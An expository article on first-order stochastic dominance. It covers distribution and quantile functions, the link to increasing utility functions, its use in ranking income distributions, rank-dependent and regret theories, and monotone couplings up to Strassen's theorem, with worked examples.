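# Stochastic dominance and the comparison of welfare distributions

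## What does it mean for one distribution to dominate another?

Stochastic dominance is a way of ranking probability distributions. In its basic form, first-order dominance, one distribution dominates another when, for every level of the outcome, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level. Economists use it to compare investments and other gambles, as well as the incomes of populations. It requires almost no knowledge of people's tastes, because everyone who prefers more to less must agree with a first-order ranking. But it leaves many pairs of distributions unranked.

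Several fields arrived at the idea separately. The statistician E. L. Lehmann (1955), in *Ordered Families of Distributions*, compared ways to define precisely the idea that large values of a parameter go with large values of a random quantity. J. P. Quirk and Rubin Saposnik brought the ordering into economics in 1962. Levy's (1992) survey, *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, mentions uses as early as 1932 but dates the extensive work in economics, finance and operations research from 1969–1970. Statisticians usually call first-order dominance the "usual stochastic order".

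### Random variables, distributions and quantiles

A random variable is a number that depends on how things turn out, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payout on a lottery ticket. Each way things could turn out is a state, and the random variable attaches one number to each state. Here are three random variables, A, B and C, on four equally likely states:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
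| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| B | 15 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 26.25 |
| C | 20 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 25 |

The table can also show the incomes of four people under three policies. The columns keep their order, so column 3 is always the same state or person.

The distribution of a random variable gives its values and their probabilities, but not which state brings which value. The distribution function, F(x), is a standard way to write it down, and gives the probability of a value at or below x. For a population, F(x) is the share of people with incomes at or below x. In A, F(10) is 1/4, F(20) is 1/2, and F rises in steps until it reaches 1 at 40.

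The quantile function, Q(p), is the inverse of the distribution function. It takes a rank p between 0 and 1 and gives the value at that rank when outcomes are ordered from lowest to highest. In *An Introduction to the Theory of Stochastic Orders*, Belzunce (2010) defines Q(p) as the smallest x at which F(x) is at least p, so it is defined even where the distribution function jumps. For incomes, the quantile curve is often easier to read than the distribution function. Foster, Seth and colleagues (2013) point out in a World Bank book, *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, that the median and quartiles are points on the quantile curve, and the mean is its average height.

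### First-order dominance

A distribution F first-order dominates a distribution G when F(x) ≤ G(x) at every x.

The direction of the inequality is easy to get wrong. F(x) is the chance of ending up at x or below, so the better distribution has the *lower* curve. The condition may be easier to understand in terms of the chance of getting at least x dollars. Wolitzky's lecture slides, *Comparing Risky Prospects*, use this version, in which F must offer the better chance for every amount x (the formal definition allows ties).

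The inequality reverses for quantiles, so F dominates G when F's quantile is at least as high as G's at every rank. *Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport* (2025) gives this condition as equivalent to F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x. To see why, suppose first that F(x) ≤ G(x) everywhere, and let q be F's quantile at rank p, the value where F first reaches p. Then G(q) ≥ F(q) ≥ p, so G's quantile at p is at most q. Conversely, suppose G's quantile is no higher than F's at every rank. For any x, let p = F(x). F's quantile at p is at most x, so G's is too, which means G(x) ≥ p = F(x).

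The three distribution functions, at each value where one of them jumps, are:

| x | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |

B dominates A. In sorted order, B is (15, 20, 30, 40) and A is (10, 20, 30, 40), so B is higher at the lowest rank and equal at the other three. The distribution functions differ only from 10 up to 15, where A's is one quarter and B's is zero. MIT's lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* describe dominance as the result of transferring probability upwards. Here, moving the quarter at 10 up to 15 turns A into B.

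Yet under B, the third entry in the original table falls from 30 to 20 and the fourth from 40 to 30. First-order dominance allows this because sorting discards the information about which column each value came from.

Foster and colleagues also require F to be strictly better somewhere, so that no distribution dominates itself. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) uses the weak version given above, which is more convenient for theory because it makes dominance a partial order.

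### Why some pairs have no ranking

C has no first-order ranking against A or B because its curve crosses both of theirs. At the two lowest ranks, C has higher values than both, with 20 against 10 or 15 and then 25 against 20. At the two highest ranks its values are lower, with 25 against 30 and then 30 against 40.

This is different from a tie, which would mean that C is exactly as good as A and exactly as good as B. Dominance doesn't imply that. Someone who needs 20 to cover the rent would pick C, which guarantees it, while someone who has no use for less than 40 would pick A or B.

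Comparing means would rank every pair of distributions, but a higher mean does not imply dominance. Dominance does imply a mean at least as high, as Arnold and colleagues note, yet B has a higher mean than C without dominating it. Belzunce gives the example of two devices with random lifetimes, the first with a mean of about 0.89 and the second with a mean of 2. The first is more likely to survive to any given time before 1, and the second is more likely to survive to any given time after that, so the first is the better choice for a short job. Comparing variances and other summary statistics as well is not enough either. Arnold and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Brockett and Kahane that no finite number of inequalities between moments (the mean, the mean square and so on) implies first-order dominance.

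According to Wolitzky's slides, first-order dominance cannot rank "most distributions", because their curves cross. The condition must hold at every x, so a single value in the tail can violate it. If A's best outcome were 41 instead of 40, B would no longer dominate A, even though the distributions would be almost unchanged.

### A partial order on distributions, a preorder on random variables

A partial order is a ranking that has three properties and may leave some pairs unranked. It is reflexive, so everything ranks at least as high as itself. It is transitive, so if F dominates G and G dominates H, then F dominates H, because F(x) ≤ G(x) ≤ H(x) at every x. It is also antisymmetric, so if two things each rank at least as high as the other, they are the same. Fritz (2018), in *Antisymmetry of the stochastic order on all ordered topological spaces*, explains why this holds for distributions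 on the number line. If F and G dominate each other, their distribution functions are equal at every x, and a distribution function determines its distribution.

First-order dominance is not antisymmetric on random variables. Let B* be the gamble that pays (15, 20, 30, 40) in states 1 to 4. B and B* have the same distribution, so each dominates the other, but they pay different amounts in three of the four states. Because first-order dominance on random variables is reflexive and transitive but not antisymmetric, it is only a preorder. Writers often say loosely that one random variable dominates another, which is harmless as long as everyone remembers that the comparison depends only on the two distributions.

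### Dominance in every state

Statewise dominance is an older and stricter idea than first-order dominance, and it does depend on which states the payoffs occur in. One gamble statewise dominates another when it pays at least as much in every state. This implies first-order dominance: if B* never pays less than A, then whenever B* pays x or less, so does A, and the chance of x or less is therefore at least as great under A. B* statewise dominates A, since it pays 5 more in state 1 and the same in the others. B does not, because although it pays 5 more than A in state 1 and 20 more in state 2, it pays 10 less in each of states 3 and 4.

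The step from B* to B relies on a premise that the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, calls Stochasticism, the claim that two prospects with the same probability distribution over outcomes are equally good. He illustrates it with a card game in which Lottie may win a scooter. One gamble pays if the card is red, another if it is a diamond. The red gamble statewise dominates the diamond gamble, because every diamond is red. If the second gamble instead pays on a club, the red gamble no longer statewise dominates it, since Lottie would do worse with the red gamble whenever a club came up. But the club gamble has the same one-in-four chance of a scooter as the diamond gamble, so by Stochasticism the two are equally good, and the red gamble is at least as good as both.

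The same two steps show that B is at least as good as A, even though B gives less than A half of the time. B* is at least as good as A because it never gives less, and B is as good as B* because each amount has the same probability under both.

Arnold and colleagues give an even smaller example. One prospect pays 0 or 2/3 with equal chance, and the other pays 1/3 or 1 with equal chance, so the second dominates. If both pay their higher amounts in the same state, the second always pays 1/3 more. If the second pays its higher amount when the first pays its lower one, the second pays more in one state, 1 against 0, and less in the other, 1/3 against 2/3. Each prospect has the same distribution in both arrangements.

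Statewise dominance is the less disputed of the two premises, and Russell counts it among the least controversial principles in the normative theory of decision. Stochasticism is widely accepted but has critics, mostly over outcomes that are infinite in value or impossible to compare. With ordinary sums of money, the more likely mistake is to leave something important out of the outcomes. Suppose the person's house burns down in state 3. Getting 20 instead of 30 may then hurt them far more than the same loss would in another state, and a distribution of money alone leaves that out. Russell's outcomes include everything that affects how good the result is, and stochasticism is plausible only if outcomes are understood that way.

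### One curve for a risk and for a population

A utility function, U, assigns each outcome a number representing how much a person values it. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. A social welfare function assigns each distribution of income or welfare a number representing how good it is.

Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, use a single formula for both:

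W = ∫ U(x) dF(x)

With four equally likely states, or four people, W is the average of four values of U. Let U be the square root, so that each extra unit of money adds less to U than the one before. Then W is about 4.86 for A, 5.04 for B and 4.99 for C. If the columns are states, these are the expected utilities of one person choosing between three gambles. If the columns are people, a utilitarian social planner gets the same numbers by converting each income into a measure of well-being and averaging the results. Gajdos and Weymark add that the planner applies the same U to everybody, and that U need not be anyone's actual utility function.

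Because the formula is the same, theorems about risk also apply to inequality. This borrowing began in earnest in September 1970, when the *Journal of Economic Theory* published Anthony Atkinson's article on inequality and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's article on risk in the same issue. Hugh Dalton had suggested in 1920 that anyone measuring inequality should spell out the values behind the measure, and according to the Wellington working paper *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), Atkinson's article finally did this.

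The justification for ranking gambles by dominance does not carry over so easily to income distributions. If A and B are gambles, one person faces both the possible loss of 10 in state 3 and the possible gain of 20 in state 2, and can weigh one against the other. If they are income distributions, the third and fourth people each lose 10 and the gains go to somebody else. *Rank-dominance in income distributions* (Saposnik, 1981) gives an example with two people. Incomes of (5, 3) dominate incomes of (2, 4) once both are sorted, but the second person is worse off with 3 than with 4. To call the dominant distribution better, one has to accept anonymity, the principle that swapping people's positions does not change how good a distribution is. This is an ethical claim that the theory of risk does not establish.

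Comparing distribution functions also assumes that population size doesn't matter. F(x) gives only the *share* of the population at or below x, so a society of four and a society of four million can have exactly the same curve. Gajdos and Weymark state explicitly that comparing income distributions in this way treats all permutations and replications of a distribution as equivalent. Ignoring population size makes no difference when two policies affect the same population, but it is a substantial commitment when the populations differ in size.

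*Risk and Inequality Perceptions*, a paper from the London School of Economics, accepts that ordering incomes is formally much like ordering risks, but suggests that people's perceptions of inequality and of risk may rest on quite different premises. Someone could sensibly prefer B to A as a gamble and still object to B as a policy.

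## Why does dominance amount to agreement among all increasing utility functions?

The definition of first-order dominance compares two distribution functions and doesn't mention preferences. That people who prefer more to less must accept its rankings is a theorem:

F first-order dominates G if and only if E_F[u] ≥ E_G[u] for every increasing utility function u.

Here E_F[u] is the expected utility of F for someone with utility function u, and the theorem covers every u for which both expectations are finite. "Increasing" means u never falls as the outcome rises, so u may be flat in places. Mosler and Scarsini (1991) use the word the same way in *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance*.

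### Dominance implies agreement

Suppose that u is smooth and that no outcome is below zero. Someone who ends up with x has u(0) plus all the small additions to utility between 0 and x. The addition at level t is u′(t)dt, and the person gets it whenever the outcome exceeds t, which has probability 1 − F(t). So

E_F[u] = u(0) + ∫ u′(t)[1 − F(t)] dt.

Durham University's *Stochastic Processes* (2021) gives this formula for the case u(0) = 0. Writing the same thing for G and subtracting gives

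E_F[u] − E_G[u] = ∫ u′(t)[G(t) − F(t)] dt.

The slope u′(t) is never negative, because u is increasing. If F dominates G, the bracket is never negative either, so the integral can't be negative. The formula is also useful in other proofs, because it separates the person's tastes, which determine the slope, from the two gambles, which determine the bracket. *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion* (2026), for example, starts from it to prove a similar theorem for a narrower class of utility functions.

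For B and A, the bracket is 1/4 between 10 and 15 and zero everywhere else. B's advantage in expected utility is therefore [u(15) − u(10)]/4, which cannot be negative if u is increasing. It is about 0.18 when u is the square root, matching the gap between 5.04 and 4.86 found earlier, and 1.25 when u(x) = x, which is the difference between the means.

Some utility functions have jumps, like that of the person who needs 20 for the rent, and there u′ does not exist. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) avoids derivatives by approximating u with a sum of steps. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, the sum is exact:

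E_F[u] = u(x₁) + Σ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] × (the chance under F of getting at least xᵢ), summing from i = 2 to n.

No step is negative, and dominance makes each of these chances at least as high under F as under G. Wolitzky instead proves the same direction by pairing the outcomes of the two gambles so that F's outcome is never lower than G's.

### Agreement implies dominance

For the converse, suppose that F does not dominate G. Then F(x*) > G(x*) at some value x*. A person whose utility is 0 up to x* and 1 above it has an expected utility equal to the chance of getting more than x*. This chance is 1 − F(x*) under F and the larger number 1 − G(x*) under G, so someone with an increasing utility function prefers G.

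By this argument, A does not dominate B, because someone who needs more than 10 is certain to get it from B but has only a 3/4 chance with A. No step function favours A over B, because B's curve is never above A's.

Excluding such all-or-nothing utility functions as unrealistic would not rank any more pairs. Distribution functions are continuous from the right, so if F(x*) > G(x*), the gap persists for a short stretch above x*. A smooth u that rises steeply over that stretch, and only very slightly elsewhere, still favours G. Ranking more pairs requires excluding broader classes of utility function, as the second-order theory does by admitting only concave ones.

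### Two people who disagree about B and C

B and C each have a one-quarter chance of paying 20 and a one-quarter chance of paying 30. In the other half of cases, B pays 15 or 40 with equal chance, while C always pays 25. C therefore has the higher expected utility exactly when

2u(25) > u(15) + u(40).

With the square root, B is better, as the earlier figures of 5.04 and 4.99 show. With the natural logarithm, the left side is about 6.44 and the right side about 6.40, so C is better. Both functions are strictly increasing and economists use both routinely, so people can disagree about B and C without having unusual preferences.

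### From statistics to economics

The ordering began in statistics, without reference to utility. According to the memorial article *Remembering Erich Lehmann*, Lehmann's 1953 work on rank tests was where he tested the null hypothesis that two samples come from the same distribution against the alternative that one is "stochastically larger". Mosler and Scarsini credit the general order to Lehmann's 1955 paper.

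Quirk and Saposnik (1962), in *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions*, connected the ordering to increasing utility functions. "Admissible" is a term from statistical decision theory for an option that no available alternative dominates. Hadar and Russell (1969), in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, added the name "stochastic dominance" and a second rule, for people who dislike risk. Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy arrived at both rules independently in the same year. *Modularity Classes and Boundary Effects in Multivariate Stochastic Dominance* (2018) credits Hadar and Russell with introducing stochastic dominance and with the first proof that the condition on the curves is sufficient for agreement. The first credit is too generous given Lehmann's work, and the account leaves out Quirk and Saposnik.

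The theorem was useful because it replaced infinitely many inequalities, one for each utility function, with a single comparison of two curves. An economist could predict a choice without knowing the chooser's utility function. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) attributes the popularity of dominance in economics to the fact that economists usually assume that utility is increasing and that people maximise its expected value.

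The main alternative in finance was to compare gambles by their mean and variance alone, which can conflict with dominance. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate an argument that the insurance theorist Karl Borch made in 1969. One lottery ticket pays 25 or −5 with equal chance, so its mean is 10 and its variance is 225. Another pays 45 or −5 with equal chance, so its mean is 20 and its variance is 625. The second ticket dominates the first, so anyone who prefers 45 to 25 would prefer the second ticket. But an investor who looks only at mean and variance might decide that the higher mean just offsets the higher variance, and be indifferent.

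Borch concluded that mean-variance analysis was incoherent. Johnstone and Lindley think this goes too far, and side with a 1977 reply by David Baron. Without restrictions on the gambles, expected utility depends only on mean and variance when u is quadratic, of the form 2ax − x². This function rises up to x = a and then falls. Indifference between the two tickets requires a = 35, which makes 25 and 45 equally good because both are 10 from the peak. Mean-variance analysis is therefore consistent with dominance as long as no payoff lies beyond the peak.

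Hadar and Russell later applied dominance to investment. *Stochastic dominance and diversification* (Hadar and Russell, 1971) describes the theorems linking dominance to preference as the foundation for its use in problems of behaviour under uncertainty. Much of their later survey, *Decision making with stochastic dominance* (Hadar and Russell, 1974), concerns the conditions under which an investor does best to diversify.

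### What follows from dominance, and what preserves it

The theorem implies that the dominant distribution's mean is at least as high, because the mean is expected utility when u(x) = x. Durham University's notes extend this result to odd powers such as x³ and to exponentials. The dominant distribution's variance can be larger or smaller. The ticket that pays 45 has a larger variance than the one it dominates, while B has a smaller variance than A.

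Strict dominance, where F(x) is also below G(x) somewhere, cannot hold between distributions with the same finite mean. The difference between the means is the integral of G(x) − F(x). If this gap is never negative and is positive at some point, it is positive over an interval, so the integral is positive. A and C have the same mean, so neither strictly dominates the other. Peter Fishburn's *Stochastic Dominance and Moments of Distributions* (1980) generalises the result. Under strict dominance of order n, the first n moments cannot all be equal if they are finite.

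A strictly dominant distribution need not have a higher mean if the means are infinite. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, describes the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. The mean prize is infinite. Adding a dollar to every prize gives a strictly dominant game, but its mean is also infinite.

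If X dominates Y and g is an increasing function, then g(X) dominates g(Y), because applying g and then any increasing utility function u gives an increasing function of the original outcome. An income tax that never leaves a higher earner with less than a lower earner therefore preserves dominance, but a badly designed benefit might not. Suppose the government pays 6 to everyone with an income below 15. A becomes (16, 20, 30, 40) in sorted order, B stays at (15, 20, 30, 40), and now A dominates B.

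**Mixtures.** A coin toss can decide which of two gambles is played. If F dominates G, then "F on heads, H on tails" dominates "G on heads, H on tails" for any third gamble H. The distribution function of a mixture is the weighted average of its two gambles' distribution functions, so the H terms cancel when the two mixtures are compared. The converse holds for the same reason, as long as heads has a positive probability.

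If X dominates Y, and Z is independent of each of them, then X + Z dominates Y + Z. For any fixed value z, X + z dominates Y + z because adding a constant is an increasing transformation. Independence means that conditioning on Z = z does not change the distribution of X or Y, so the distributions of X + Z and Y + Z are mixtures of those of X + z and Y + z, with the same weights on each z. Such mixing preserves dominance.

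Without independence this can fail. Suppose someone owes exactly what B pays in each of the four states. They end up with 0 in every state if they hold B, and with −5, −20, 10 and 10 if they hold A. B dominates A, but B minus the debt does not dominate A minus the debt, because A gives them an even chance of a profit and B gives them none.

### People who do not maximise expected utility

The theorem applies to people who maximise expected utility, and many people don't. Starmer reviews the evidence, beginning with a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. The first is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain $1 million in the first case and the 10% chance of $5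 million in the second.

No utility function allows both choices. The second pair replaces an 89% chance of $1 million in both options of the first pair with an 89% chance of nothing, and under expected utility a change common to both options doesn't affect which one is better. But neither choice violates dominance, because in each pair the option with the larger top prize also has the larger chance of paying nothing, so the distribution functions cross. A theory can therefore account for Allais's choices and still satisfy dominance, as most of the theories that Starmer reviews do. He reports a widely held view that any satisfactory theory of choice should satisfy dominance.

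One popular idea is that people give probabilities more or less weight than they deserve. In the simplest version, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by a weight π(p) that depends on its probability p. Suppose that a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.04 and a 2% chance a weight of 0.06, and that utility equals money. Three gambles then have these values:

| Gamble | Simple weights | Rank-dependent weights |
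|---|---|---|
| Plain: 2% chance of 100 | 6 | 6 |
| Split: 1% chance of 100, 1% chance of 99 | 7.96 | 5.98 |
| Long shot: 1% chance of 175 | 7 | 7 |

Plain dominates Split, but Split ranks higher under simple weights because dividing one prize into two nearly identical prizes raises the total weight from 0.06 to 0.08. Starmer credits Fishburn with noticing in 1978 that the only general way to prevent this is to make every weight equal to its probability, which reduces the theory to expected utility.

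Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, solves the problem by applying π to the chance of doing *at least* as well as a given outcome. In Split, the prize of 100 gets π(1%) = 0.04. The prize of 99 gets only what is left after subtracting this from π(2%), which is 0.02. The general formula is the earlier sum of steps with π applied to each chance:

V = u(x₁) + Σ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] × π(the chance of getting at least xᵢ).

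If F dominates G, each of these chances is at least as high under F. Since π is increasing, each weight is at least as high too, and so is V. For B and A, the difference in V is [1 − π(3/4)][u(15) − u(10)]. A pessimist with π(p) = p² gives the worst outcome a weight of 7/16, compared with 1/4 under expected utility, but still ranks B at least as high as A.

The original prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, uses the simple weights for gambles like these three. To prevent violations of dominance, Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people first "edit" their options, discarding any they can see are dominated. But people may fail to notice the dominance and still choose the worse gamble. Even when they notice it, their choices can form a cycle. Someone with the weights above would choose Plain over Split because of the editing rule, Split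 over Long shot because 7.96 is more than 7, and Long shot over Plain because 7 is more than 6. Quiggin called this kind of result "undesirable". Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the theory uses rank-dependent weights, so it satisfies dominance without editing.

Regret theory violates dominance for a different reason. It says that people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option in the same state, and that large differences matter disproportionately. Take three equally likely states and two gambles with the same distribution, one paying (30, 20, 10) and the other (20, 10, 30). The first is better by 10 in two states and the second is better by 20 in one, so if regret grows with the square of the difference, people prefer the second, by 400 to 200. Raising the first gamble's top payoff from 30 to 31 makes it strictly dominant, but people still prefer the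 second, by 400 to 221. Anyone who chooses this way rejects Stochasticism, the premise that gambles with the same distribution are equally good. Regret theory also allows preferences to run in cycles, but dominance can still be useful when they do. *Stochastic dominance in nonlinear utility theory* (1989) applies the first few orders of dominance to a general utility model that permits such cycles.

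## How can two random outcomes be paired to show dominance?

The gamble B* from the first section has the same distribution as B but never pays less than A, so B's dominance over A is obvious without comparing distribution functions. A rearrangement like this exists whenever one distribution first-order dominates another. This is also true for outcomes that are not numbers, such as bundles of goods, even if many of the bundles cannot be ranked against each other.

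### Couplings

A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution of two random variables in which the first variable has the first distribution and the second variable has the second. It specifies how often each outcome of the first variable occurs together with each outcome of the second.

Roch (2023), in *Modern Discrete Probability*, begins with two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.5 and another that does so with probability 0.6. Tossing them separately is one way to pair their outcomes, or one coupling. Another coupling uses a single number U, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The first coin counts as heads if U is at most 0.5, and the second counts as heads if U is at most 0.6.

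| | Both heads | Only the 0.6 coin | Only the 0.5 coin | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tosses | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One shared U | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

In both rows, the coins land heads 50% and 60% of the time. But when they share U, the 0.5 coin lands heads only when the 0.6 coin does. This pairing is a monotone coupling, meaning that one variable is never below the other.

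The same method shows that the number of heads in 100 tosses is stochastically larger for the 0.6 coin than for the 0.5 coin. If we draw a new U for each pair of tosses, the 0.6 coin lands heads whenever the 0.5 coin does, so its total is never lower, and dominance follows. This is easier than working from the distribution functions, which requires comparing long sums of binomial probabilities.

### The quantile coupling

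For distributions of numbers, one recipe finds a monotone coupling whenever there is one. Draw a single rank U, uniformly between 0 and 1, and read both quantile functions at that rank. For A and B the result is:

| U | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 20 | 20 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 30 | 30 |
| above 3/4 | 40 | 40 |

These are the same pairs that A and B* gave.

To check that this is a coupling, take any distribution function F. Its quantile at rank U is the smallest value at which F is at least U, so the quantile is at most x exactly when U ≤ F(x). Since U is uniform, this happens with probability F(x), so the quantile has distribution F, as a coupling requires.

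The quantile coupling leads to a second description of first-order dominance:

F dominates G if and only if some coupling of F and G never puts F's variable below G's.

If such a coupling exists, F's variable statewise dominates G's, which implies first-order dominance. Conversely, if F first-order dominates G, then F's quantile is at least as high as G's at every rank, as shown in the first section. The quantile coupling therefore gives F's variable a value at least as high as G's for every value of U.

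For outcomes on the number line, the quantile coupling is enough to determine whether one dominates the other. It puts C ahead of B half of the time and behind the other half, so no other pairing could show that either one dominates.

Wolitzky uses such a pairing to prove that everyone who prefers more to less ranks the dominant outcome X at least as high as Y. If X is never below Y in the pairing, then u(X) is never below u(Y) for any increasing utility function u, so the average of u(X) can't be below the average of u(Y).

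### A coupling is a construction

A monotone coupling doesn't show how two variables actually move together. Roch points out that dominance doesn't require them to belong to the same experiment. A could be a lottery held this year and B a lottery held in another country ten years later. Even when A and B occur together, as in the original table, B can pay less than A half of the time. If they were independent, B would pay less than A with probability 3/8.

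There can also be several monotone couplings of the same two distributions. Suppose three people have incomes of 10, 20 and 30, and a year later the incomes are 20, 30 and 40. The quantile coupling moves everybody up by 10. Another monotone coupling leaves two people at 20 and 30 and moves the poorest from 10 to 40. A third coupling, which is not monotone, moves the person with 30 down to 20 and the other two up to 30 and 40. The two distributions are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from them who gained.

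Both monotone couplings have an average move of 10, the difference between the means. Juillet (2014) notes in *Stability of the Shadow Projection and the Left-Curtain Coupling* that no coupling has a smaller average move. The quantile coupling moves everyone, while the other moves as few people as possible.

Lindvall (1999), in *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination*, proved that when one distribution dominates another, some monotone coupling makes the two variables equal as often as any coupling could. The construction first sets the variables equal on the probability that the two distributions share. Removing this shared part subtracts the same amount from both sides of every inequality in the definition of dominance, so what remains of one distribution still dominates what remains of the other. A monotone coupling of the remainders completes the construction.

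### Outcomes that are only partly ranked

Suppose that an outcome records whether a person has each of two goods: (1,1) means both, (1,0) only the first, (0,1) only the second and (0,0) neither. Having both is at least as good as any other outcome, and every outcome is at least as good as having neither, but (1,0) and (0,1) are not ranked against each other. Since the outcomes can no longer all be ordered from lowest to highest, there are no ranks at which to evaluate a quantile function.

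There is an obvious way to extend dominance to such outcomes. On the number line, it compares the chances of getting at least x, for every x. One could likewise compare the chances of getting something at least as good as a, for every outcome a. But this turns out to be too weak. Let P put probability 1/2 on each of (0,0) and (1,1), and let Q put 1/2 on each of (1,0) and (0,1):

| Event | P | Q |
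|---|---|---|
| At least as good as (0,0) | 1 | 1 |
| At least as good as (1,0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least as good as (0,1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least as good as (1,1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| At least one good | 1/2 | 1 |

P passes all four tests of the form "at least as good as a". But P leaves the person with neither good half the time, while Q always provides one. Every coupling therefore puts P's outcome below Q's at least half the time, so no monotone coupling puts P above Q.

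Only the last row of the table shows this. The outcomes with at least one good form an upper set, meaning a set that contains every outcome at least as good as any of its members. This set has two lowest members, (1,0) and (0,1), so it can't be defined as all outcomes at least as good as a single outcome a. Its probability is the second row plus the third minus the fourth, because adding the second and third rows counts (1,1) twice. Since the fourth row is subtracted, P's advantage there counts against it in the fifth.

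People who prefer more to less can easily disagree about P and Q. If the goods are a left and a right glove, P is better, because one glove is of little use. If they are two keys to the same door, Q is better, because the second key adds nothing.

The full definition therefore says that P dominates Q when P gives every upper set at least as much probability as Q does. On the number line, the upper sets are the sets of all values above some x, with or without x, so this agrees with the original definition. Mosler and Scarsini distinguish this order from the weaker one based on "at least as good as a", and show that testing every upper set is equivalent to testing every increasing function. An increasing function with finitely many values is a constant plus a sum of steps, each of which adds a fixed positive amount on an upper set.

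### Strassen's theorem

Using all upper sets is enough to bring the couplings back:

P assigns every upper set at least as much probability as Q does if and only if there is a coupling in which the outcome drawn from P is, with probability 1, at least as good as the outcome drawn from Q.

Probabilists call this Strassen's theorem, after Strassen (1965), *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*. One direction is again easy, because if P's outcome is always at least as good as Q's, it lies in an upper set whenever Q's does.

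The other direction needs some conditions only when there are infinitely many outcomes. Lindvall assumes that the outcomes form a Polish space. Examples include the number line, lists of numbers and many spaces of random paths. The order must also be closed, meaning that if xₙ is at least as good as yₙ for every n, and the two sequences converge to x and y, then x is at least as good as y. Lindvall's proof does not use antisymmetry, so a preorder is enough. Skala (1993), in another paper called *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, extended Strassen's results to arbitrary Hausdorff spaces, a much larger class.

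### A proof for finitely many outcomes

Roch proves the finite case by imagining probability as water flowing through pipes. The network has four parts:

- A source has a pipe to each outcome x in a left-hand column, with capacity P(x).
- Each x in the left-hand column has a pipe of unlimited capacity to every outcome y in a right-hand column that is no better than x.
- Each y in the right-hand column has a pipe of capacity Q(y) to a sink.
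- There are no other pipes.

The pipes leaving the source have a total capacity of 1, so the flow cannot exceed 1. A flow of 1 would fill every pipe at the source and every pipe at the sink. The amount running from x to y would then be the probability of the pair (x, y) in a monotone coupling. So we need to show that a flow of 1 is possible.

By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity that must be closed to separate the source from the sink. Closing every pipe at the source separates them and removes a capacity of 1. The largest flow is therefore 1 unless closing some other set of pipes with a smaller total capacity also separates them.

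Nobody can afford to close a pipe of unlimited capacity, so a saboteur must work at the two ends. Let K be the set of outcomes whose pipes to the sink stay open. Closing the other pipes at the sink costs 1 − Q(K). The saboteur must also cut off the supply to every outcome that is at least as good as some member of K, since water from there would otherwise reach the sink. These outcomes form an upper set, K↑, which contains K. The total cost is therefore at least

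P(K↑) + 1 − Q(K).

Since P dominates Q, P(K↑) ≥ Q(K↑), and Q(K↑) ≥ Q(K) because K↑ contains K. Every cut therefore has capacity at least 1, so a flow of 1 exists, which gives a monotone coupling.

Jukna and Sergeev (2025), in *Coupling Probability Distributions*, give a proof that also suggests how to find the coupling. They write the problem as a linear programme that maximises the total probability paired, and they improve an incomplete pairing by changing which outcomes are paired with each other.

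Suppose, for example, that S puts probability 1/2 on each of (0,0) and (1,0), and Q puts 1/2 on each of (1,0) and (0,1). Q dominates S, but not every pairing shows this. If we first pair S's (0,0) with Q's (1,0), only Q's (0,1) is left for S's (1,0), and those two outcomes can't be ranked. We can fix this by re-pairing Q's (1,0) with S's (1,0), and then pairing S's (0,0) with Q's (0,1).

In larger problems, one swap may force another, creating a chain of swaps. If no chain leads to unused probability, the search has found an upper set that violates dominance. For example, suppose we try to show that P dominates Q. We can pair Q's (1,0) with P's (1,1), but Q's (0,1) then needs the same partner, and swapping leaves (1,0) without one. The outcomes at least as good as (1,0) or (0,1) are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), which form the upper set "at least one good" from the table.

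Dominance can also be described by moving probability through the order itself. *Stochastic monotonicity from an Eulerian viewpoint* (2014) shows that, on a countable set of outcomes, dominance holds exactly when a flow exists on a directed graph that represents the order. This extends the idea that one distribution dominates another when a series of upward transfers turns the second into the first.

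### Whose theorem is it?

The central result of Strassen's paper, Theorem 7, is more general. It gives a condition under which two distributions have a joint distribution in a chosen closed and convex collection, and monotone couplings form one such collection. But Lindvall notes that Strassen mentioned dominance only briefly, as a possible application of Theorem 11, and never wrote out the condition for it. Lindvall therefore calls the name of the dominance theorem "formally misleading".

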